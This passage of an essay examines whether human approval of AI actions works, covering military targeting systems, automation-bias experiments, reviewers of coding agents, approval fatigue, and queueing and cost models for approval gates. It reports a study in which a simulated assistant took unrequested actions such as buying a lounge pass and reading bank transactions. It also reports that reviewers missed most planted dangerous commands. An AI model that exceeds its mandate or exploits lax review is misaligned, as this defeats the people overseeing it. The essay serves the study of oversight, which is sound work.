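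The US was revising its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, describes a presidential memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. It also describes a new targeting doctrine, which the military approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine outlines an expected move from systems in which a person initiates each action (in the loop) to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (on the loop). It states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", but also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

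When people monitor a system instead of approving its actions, someone has to actually do the monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Officials on four described project requirements that did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Ten is a small sample, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

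In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap. Tan favors updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them.

### Nuclear launch

The US has committed to requiring human approval for the use of nuclear weapons, with no exception for speed. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in executing such a decision. President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

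These commitments are legally weaker than they sound because a statement of policy does not create a criminal offense or cut off funding. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2023 bill, would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so after detection and briefing a president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch. Governments still accept the delay of human approval because there is only one decision to make and a mistaken launch could be worse than a late one. The balance is the opposite for a power company's recloser, which acts often and does little damage when it is wrong.

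A few minutes can also be enough if the person has knowledge the machine lacks. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles.

### Sixty seconds and twenty seconds

In the 2003 Iraq war, the crews of Patriot missile batteries, American air defense systems that can fire automatically or wait for an operator, had no such independent knowledge. On March 23, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The jet's identification signal was not working, and the operators, who had trained to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute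 to decide. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed. A delay would therefore probably have helped even if the operators had not used it to review the decision.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until a person made it ready. On April 2 a battery's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as it could and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Nobody had given an order to shoot, but the officer had in effect approved the launch without knowing it.

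The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005 and found that its operating procedures were largely automatic. Those procedures would have made sense under heavy missile attack, but no such attack came. The batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, yet the crews kept the automatic settings. The board recommended more operator oversight.

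The second case concerns people as targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the military knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm from a voice that the target was male. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to Hamas.

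The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and its own directives. The two accounts conflict on what the software did and how carefully people checked its output. Officers could have been required to verify each target and still have spent only 20 seconds on it, so the denial does not establish how long they took.

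Reviewers in the two cases were rushed for different reasons. The Patriot crew had a minute because they believed a missile was approaching fast. In Abraham's account, the military often struck the men at home, where an officer could have spent an hour on the file without putting anyone at immediate risk. Officers had 20 seconds because of the number of targets commanders wanted to approve, and commanders could have chosen a lower number. Automation bias could have affected both groups.

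### UN talks on a common standard

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Campaigners want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control", a stricter standard than the American "appropriate levels" of judgment. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they instructed a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group's drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the two standards.

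The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a result. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it backed further consultations 166 to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. Even if the Geneva talks agree on draft elements, governments would still have to negotiate a binding text from them. That text would apply only to countries that ratified it, and those with the most advanced weapons have the least reason to ratify.

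### Exceptions for speed

Both California and the Pentagon made exceptions for systems that act quickly, though speed is one of the main reasons to require a person's approval. SB 833 would have released a system from the approval requirement if waiting disrupted it. Its definition of an automated decision system also left out firewalls and antivirus software, which have to block attacks before a person could review them. Directive 3000.09 exempts defenses against time-critical attacks. Pressure to avoid delay is also growing. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment. The memo concerns permission to field the equipment and doesn't change the rules for using it, but the argument against delay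 is stronger when a drone is seconds away.

Requiring prior approval is often a mistake when a machine must act quickly. A gas valve that needs human approval to close during an earthquake is more dangerous than one that doesn't. But speed alone doesn't distinguish the valve from an AI model that rearranges a city's power network. Both act too fast for prior approval, so both would have qualified under SB 833. The valve does one thing in response to one measurement, and engineers can test it thoroughly in advance, whereas nobody can list everything the model might do.

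People can also exercise judgment over a fast device without approving each action. California utilities switch off automatic reclosing on many lines in fire season because restoring current to a damaged line can start a fire. Someone makes that decision once, with time to think, and it applies to every later fault. The Patriot crews needed a similar decision in 2003, when there were many friendly aircraft in the sky and very few missiles.

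## Do reviewers catch errors in the time they have?

Laws that give reviewers time assume they will use it to find mistakes. Ben Green questioned this assumption in a 2022 study of government oversight policies. Researchers usually test it by giving people machine output with known errors and counting how many they catch. In three 2026 experiments with AI agents, reviewers caught between one in seven and three in five of the errors. The time they spent explains only part of the difference.

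### Automation bias

Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine's answer, leads to two kinds of error. A radiologist might call a healthy scan diseased because the software did (an error of commission) or overlook a tumor because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission).

A team at Peking University Third Hospital measured errors of commission in a randomized crossover study published in 2023. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read the same 200 knee MRI scans twice, two weeks apart, to judge whether a ligament was torn. Each clinician saw an AI's diagnosis in only one round, chosen at random. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4% and cut the average time per scan from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds.

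The clinicians made 290 mistakes when using the AI. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had given the right diagnosis without the AI but gave a wrong one after seeing the AI's wrong answer. The team attributed these 132 mistakes to automation bias. But the AI misled clinicians in only 1.7% of 8,000 readings and corrected them in 10.4%. Automation bias accounts for a large share of the remaining errors partly because the AI had corrected most of the others.

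Some of the 132 mistakes may also be ordinary inconsistency, since people who read the same scan twice don't always reach the same answer. But when clinicians had read a scan correctly without the AI, they misread it with the AI about 24% of the time if the AI was wrong, and only 0.4% of the time if the AI was right. Scans that an AI gets wrong are probably harder for people too, which would explain some of that gap but probably not all of it.

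The AI misled clinicians even though they had seen examples of its mistakes beforehand and the screen showed its confidence in each diagnosis. It misled them most often where its stated confidence was only 25%. All 20 of the clinicians interviewed afterward denied that the AI had misled them. The setting was artificial, with a single type of injury and no patients to treat, so the rates in a real clinic could be quite different.

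Explanations may not help much either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. Systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the software also showed explanations for its predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine points. Colorado wants reviewers to know the main factors behind an output, but knowing them may not be enough to spot an error.

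### People supervising AI agents

A coding agent's mistake can be hard to spot because the program often runs anyway. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks each and an agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, and let them decide when they were satisfied.

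Reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but 23 of these efforts were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. One task called for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they didn't realize what it meant.

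Those who fixed the defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect, and nobody had made the others stop, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped them. Skill probably mattered. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

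Participants seemed more alert for a short time after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect may be weaker than it looks. The fix rate also ranged from 8% on one task's defect to 75% on another's, so a different choice of tasks could have changed the overall rate substantially.

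People do somewhat better when they can easily understand what they are approving. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The interface described each action in plain language. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

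Some of the approvals were probably not mistakes. Of those 34 people, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was away. The participants also had no real money or privacy at stake.

Yan let another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly told the assistant to ask each time, so they still received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18. But when the assistant asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The groups didn't see exactly the same requests, because some rules blocked or allowed actions automatically. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that people examine each request more carefully when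 they receive fewer.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval requests. Each request interrupts the work, nearly all are harmless, and approving one takes a single click. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Repeated approval may therefore come from habit or time pressure more than from trust in the agent.

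Anthropic has published the best-known figures, which cover users of Claude Code. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic's earlier finding that users approved 93% of permission requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. By June, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had also set standing rules that let almost any command run without a request.

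A high approval rate doesn't prove that people review badly. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who rejects every dangerous request and 2.9% of the harmless ones approves 97% overall. A reviewer who rejects no dangerous requests and 3% of the harmless ones also approves 97%. In general, the approval rate is

A = 1 − [bd + (1 − b)f],

where b is the share of requests that are dangerous, d is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer rejects, and f is the share of harmless ones that the reviewer rejects. When b is very small, d has almost no effect on A. But d is what a safety rule cares about.

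Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This suggests that the same people can be critical of a proposal they understand, though a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

The simplest way to measure what reviewers miss is to plant requests that are known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, so the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that an overseer lets through, was about 86%. Testers rejected roughly 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

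This is much stronger evidence than the approval rate, but it probably overstates how careless people are with their own systems. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

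Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Most experiments on AI oversight contain far more errors than ordinary work does, so they probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors. In Yan's study, for example, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds.

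A regulator could test whether review works by asking companies to plant errors at a realistic rate and record the share that reviewers miss at different points in a shift. Airports have long tested their screeners with software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of luggage. The regulator would also need the false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that reviewers flag, because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting every action. Independent experts could then reexamine a random sample of approvals to look for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

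Field reports can't supply these rates, but they show how approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

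### How time changes the result

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, with a time limit on half of them. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their estimates overall. But in about 7% of the estimates made with its help, an expert whose first estimate had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold switched to the wrong side, matching the AI's error.

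The time limit didn't make these reversals more common, but it did make them worse, because the experts relied more on the AI and ended up further from the true value. At a rate of 7%, the whole experiment had only about 40 reversals, so it could easily have missed a modest change in how often they happened. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

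Research on automated cars distinguishes the time people need to react from the time they need to understand the situation. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when nothing was urgent. They took longer when they had been reading. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers who had five seconds' warning of an obstacle decided faster than those who had seven, but generally drove worse. In a 2014 study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

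So a driver can have both hands on the wheel well before being fit to drive. UN rules on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, partly allow for this delay by normally requiring the car to give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins to stop. A driver can see the road immediately, whereas someone called in to supervise an AI agent may have to reconstruct hundreds of earlier steps. The driving figures are therefore probably a low estimate of the time that person would need.

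The best-known example of reviewers having too little time comes from health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and doctors signed off on denying the mismatches in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 requests took about ten seconds.

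Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI, that it helped the company pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive tests, and that it denied nobody care because the review took place after treatment. But patients could still be left with the bill, and nobody can open a medical record in 1.2 seconds, the average review time. That average shows that a doctor's signature on every denial was no evidence that a doctor had considered the case, although it doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

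### When reviewers improve the result

In a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two on decisions, but showed gains on tasks that involved creating content.

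This is a problem for approval gates, since approving an action is a decision and lawmakers often want review where the AI is already quite accurate. But the experiments mostly measured average performance, and a reviewer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if they prevent one deleted database or wrongful arrest. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023. AI has since improved at many tasks, so there are probably fewer where an ordinary reviewer adds accuracy.

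Having reviewers form a judgment before seeing the machine's can reduce automation bias. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think first, such as making them wait for the AI's advice. Together these measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though people disliked the versions that helped most. But in a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who committed to an answer first agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

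Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can still be swayed by how much they trust the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors diagnosed a case, then saw a simulated AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Forced pauses when trust was high made participants less likely to accept wrong answers, but pauses when trust was low didn't make them more likely to accept right ones. Showing reasons why the AI might be wrong helped when trust was high, and showing reasons in its favor helped when trust was low.

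Another approach is to hide the machine's answer when it is likely to mislead. The Peking University team estimated from its existing readings, without a new trial, that withholding the AI's diagnosis on 16 of the 200 scans would have reduced misleading cases by 42% and corrections by only 3%. A separate simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding answers helped when the person was better at the task than the AI but not when the AI was better.

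Reviewers can also make decisions worse by disagreeing with the AI too often. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who had reason to worry about how using AI would make them look followed its advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The AI was right 85% of the time, and they replaced its answers with their own, which were right about 25% of the time. Colorado treats an employer's overrides as evidence of real review, but overrides like these would have made the decisions worse.

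### What a longer window can fix

More time helps when a reviewer could find the error but has no time to look. A Cigna doctor with ten minutes could have read the patient's record, and a driver with forty seconds could have steadied the car. Extra time also lets a reviewer form an independent judgment, ask a colleague or wait for new evidence, as the Patriot crew could have done when the British jet changed course. But the reviewer needs that time for each case, and a longer hold alone doesn't ensure it when one person must read hundreds of changes an hour.

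More time doesn't give reviewers information they lack, such as what a raw command will delete. Presenting information more clearly may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

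Giving reviewers more time also doesn't ensure that they use it. The programmers who missed hidden defects could have kept looking, but most were confident that they had finished. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people did take longer over decisions when more was at stake, yet they tended to defer more to the AI's wrong advice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. If so, reviewers will catch fewer errors in the same amount of time.

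The knee study suggests how much knowledge can matter when reviewers spend about the same time on each scan. With the AI's help, sports medicine specialists spent 8.4 seconds per scan, and orthopedists without that training spent 8.9 seconds. The specialists made an average of 3.7 mistakes each over the 200 scans, while the other orthopedists made 8.9 mistakes.

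## Can human review keep up, and what does the delay cost?

Giving reviewers more time for each case means employing more of them or sending them fewer cases. A simple formula gives the number a company needs on duty:

N = a × t ÷ u

Here a is the number of actions that need review each hour, t is the number of hours each review takes, and u is utilization, the share of a shift that reviewers spend reviewing.

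Suppose a company runs 200 AI agents, and each takes 30 consequential actions an hour, such as paying an invoice or changing a customer's record. Reviewing all 6,000 actions at two minutes each takes 200 hours of work every hour. If reviewers spend 80% of their shift on reviews, the company needs 250 of them on duty, more than one per agent. If the agents run day and night, it needs about 1,050 employees on forty-hour weeks, not counting cover for vacations. Few companies would pay for that, so a law that required it would probably lead them to give up the agents or review actions in name only.

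If only 1% of the actions need approval, 2.5 reviewers can cover all 200 agents. Reviewers could also take more care. At ten minutes per review, the same 60 actions an hour would need 12.5 reviewers, a twentieth of the original 250.

### Why queues grow so suddenly

Reviewers who are busy 99% of the time may sound efficient, but the requests waiting for them can take hours. In a standard model of a queue with one reviewer, requests arrive at random and some take longer than others. The average wait before a review starts is

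W = t × u ÷ (1 − u)

For two-minute reviews, the average wait is 8 minutes at 80% utilization, 18 minutes at 90%, 38 minutes at 95% and more than three hours at 99%. When a burst of requests creates a backlog, the reviewer can clear it only in spare time, which falls from 12 minutes per hour at 80% utilization to 36 seconds at 99%.

Teams do better than a single reviewer because whoever is free can take the next request. In the same model, with three reviewers and 60 requests an hour, the average wait is 53 seconds. If the agents send 84 requests an hour, the average wait rises to nearly nine minutes. At 90 an hour, requests arrive as fast as the reviewers can handle them, and the queue keeps growing for as long as that rate lasts.

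Real queues could easily be worse, because the model treats requests as independent. A hundred agents that hit the same expired password may all ask for help at once. A company that staffs its gate for an average day will then have its longest waits when something is going wrong.

### When a gate is worth its cost

An approval gate on a particular kind of action pays for itself when

p × d × L > r + w

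where p is the chance that the action is an error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss that catching it avoids, r is the cost of the review and w is the cost of the delay.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is an error, reviewers catch 60% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $50,000. The gate then saves an average of $30 per action. If three reviewers cost $90 an hour each and together handle 60 actions an hour, each review costs $4.50, so the gate is worth having if the delay costs less than $25.50 per action. If waiting costs $100 an hour, the delay can last up to about 15 minutes. The three reviewers would normally answer in about three minutes, and in about eleven when requests rise to 84 an hour.

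The answer changes quickly with the kind of action and with what the reviewer can see:

| Action | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Loss avoided | Saving per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion, with a clear description of what it destroys | 0.1% | 60% | $50,000 | $30.00 |
| Permanent deletion, shown as a raw command | 0.1% | 14% | $50,000 | $7.00 |
| Deletion that staff can undo for 48 hours | 0.1% | 60% | $500 | $0.30 |
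| Correction to one customer's record | 0.1% | 60% | $20 | $0.01 |

These figures are invented, except the 14%, which is roughly the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected. At that rate, the gate saves more than the review costs, but a three-minute delay at $100 an hour adds $5 and makes the gate a net loss. A better display could therefore improve this gate more than extra staff would.

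Whether an error can be reversed matters even more. If staff can restore the data within 48 hours, an error takes only a few hours of their time, and $0.30 is far too little to pay for a review. Railway probably helped its customers more by extending its 48-hour hold to deletions by software than a reviewer could have, because the hold reduces the loss from every mistaken deletion that someone notices in time. But a hold doesn't help if nobody notices the mistake within 48 hours, or if the harm is immediate, as it is when an agent publishes private data.

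The test leaves out false alarms. If reviewers reject 3% of harmless actions, and each rejection costs $100 in repeated work, that adds almost $3 per action. Companies also seldom know precisely how likely a rare error is. They can still use the test to rank their actions, since the loss from a permanent deletion is thousands of times the loss from a wrong phone number.

A company making this calculation will count only the losses it bears. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $50 million of damage. With a 60% catch rate, a gate again saves $30 per action. But a company worth $5 million can't lose more than $5 million, so the gate saves the company itself only $3, less than the review costs. It would rationally skip the review, and if the damage occurred, its customers and neighbors would bear the other $45 million. This is one of the better economic arguments for a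 legal mandate, and it applies mainly to rare and very large losses.

### Checking as the bottleneck

Some economists expect the cost of checking to limit how much anyone gains from AI. A 2025 model by Ajay Agrawal and colleagues treated AI as a tool that people operate and whose value depends on human judgment, which is scarce. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that agents are taking over much of that judgment too, while people's capacity to verify what agents have done and take responsibility for it stays scarce.

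Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation costs fall as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but verification costs fall much less because they depend on human time and on how long the consequences take to appear. People can check a chatbot's answer or a short piece of code in seconds, which Catalini and colleagues think is why these uses spread first. Many longer tasks are becoming cheap to automate but remain too expensive to verify, and a company can gain by deploying agents on them without checking the work while others bear much of the risk.

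The shortage of reviewers could also get worse. People learn to judge work partly by doing it at a junior level, so a company that automates its entry-level jobs trains fewer future reviewers. Catalini and colleagues predict this from theory but don't measure it. Their assumption that verification stays expensive is also debatable, since software can run thousands of tests on a change in the time a person takes to read its first page. They reply that using AI to check AI produces false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots.

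There is less dispute that human review limits the gains from faster coding. If a programmer needs six hours to write a change and a colleague needs four to review it, the change takes ten hours. An agent that writes it in a minute cuts the total to about four hours, which is two and a half times as fast. A faster agent would barely reduce that total, because the review would still take four hours.

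Software companies are the best place to look for this effect, because they record every proposed change (a "pull request") and its outcome. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, an analytics company, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests into their shared code but completed only 21% more tasks. Review time rose by 91%, the average pull request grew by 154%, and bugs rose by 9%. These teams may differ from others in ways besides AI use, so AI may not explain all of this.

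The most detailed evidence comes from one company with several hundred engineers, whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled in ten months, and the company's total grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

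The company did more human review but kept up mostly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total had also tripled, this works out to roughly nine times as many changes going through without human review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. These reviewers were apparently already doing as much careful review as they could or would, and approved the rest without it.

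Quality did not visibly decline: developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against requiring a person to approve every change to ordinary business software. It may also mean that human reviews had been catching fewer serious defects than people assumed. But He and colleagues warn that such measures are coarse and miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. A flaw like those that went undetected in PHP for decades would not show up in these measures.

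When reviewers are overloaded, they may rush or skip reviews instead of taking longer, so a regulator that looked only at waiting times could mistake a failing review process for an efficient one. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than comparable changes by the same people. But in public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month from about May 2025 onward. A smaller share of them received any review, though that share was rising. An earlier study, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), found that projects closed pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent about ten times faster than people's, and questioned how thorough those reviews were. *Rethinking Code Review in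 the Age of AI* (2026) describes reviewers under time pressure rushing their reviews or skipping them.

### How much people still do at Google DeepMind

AI companies may lose less to a human bottleneck than their heavy use of coding agents suggests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. According to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, a Turkish account of the report, AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it directly.

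The 88% covers people who tell an agent what to build, correct its course or write part of the change themselves. DeepMind would still need them if it removed every approval step. The figure doesn't measure time spent waiting for approval, so it doesn't prove, as opponents of mandated review could claim, that people are already slowing everything down. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian report, adds that people check all changes before release, including those they delegated entirely to an agent. A law requiring that check would currently change little at DeepMind.

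The delay will probably matter more over time. The share of changes that DeepMind delegated entirely grew from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. If people stop steering most changes, approving them could become their main role, and the delay would be easier to see. The finding of no acceleration also rested on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since credited agents with speeding up development.

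OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A uniform rule would therefore add little work in some parts of the same laboratory and a great deal in others. This added work is separate from the costs of delaying a finished frontier model.

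### When the delay does the harm

Sometimes the action waiting for approval would prevent the damage. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. According to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the flaws had existed for decades but were extremely hard to exploit. Researchers at the security company Wiz said advanced AI models had made them much easier to exploit.

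Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* reports that Amazon's cloud division saw an attempted attack on its decoy servers on October 17, four days before PHP's developers released the fixes. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that someone then posted a working attack tool online, with a video showing how it worked. The developers released the fixes a day earlier than planned. The same day, according to Hacktron, Amazon reported that attackers were already exploiting the flaws widely.

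Suppose an agent at an online shop needs a person's approval to install the fix. The update has a 1% chance of breaking the site. A reviewer would catch 60% of such problems, and each would cost only $5,000 because staff can restore the old version. The gate therefore saves an average of $30, as it did for the deletion. But if the unpatched server has a 0.2% chance each hour of a break-in that costs $50,000, each hour of delay costs an average of $100. The review itself costs $4.50, so the gate loses money if the delay exceeds about 15 minutes. A twelve-hour overnight wait would cost $1,200.

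The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations that couldn't install the fixes immediately to consider taking the affected system offline, and the EU's cybersecurity service gave similar advice. This suggests that any pause should apply to the exposed server rather than the fix. Closing a shop's website costs sales, but it also stops the attack. A legally required pause could do great damage in an emergency if it delayed the fix and left the vulnerable system running.

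Releasing the October fix quickly also had a drawback. Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* describes another flaw that got around the fix, so everyone who had updated had to update again. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* notes that the new fixes came less than a month after the first. A longer review in October might have found the remaining weakness, but every server would have stayed open to the published attack in the meantime. Installing the fix at once and continuing to examine it afterward was almost certainly better.

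For routine updates, however, some programmers wait several days before installing a new version of an open-source component, so that others have time to find any malicious code in it. When nobody is attacking the old version, the delay does little harm and can prevent a break-in.

### The case for keeping people out

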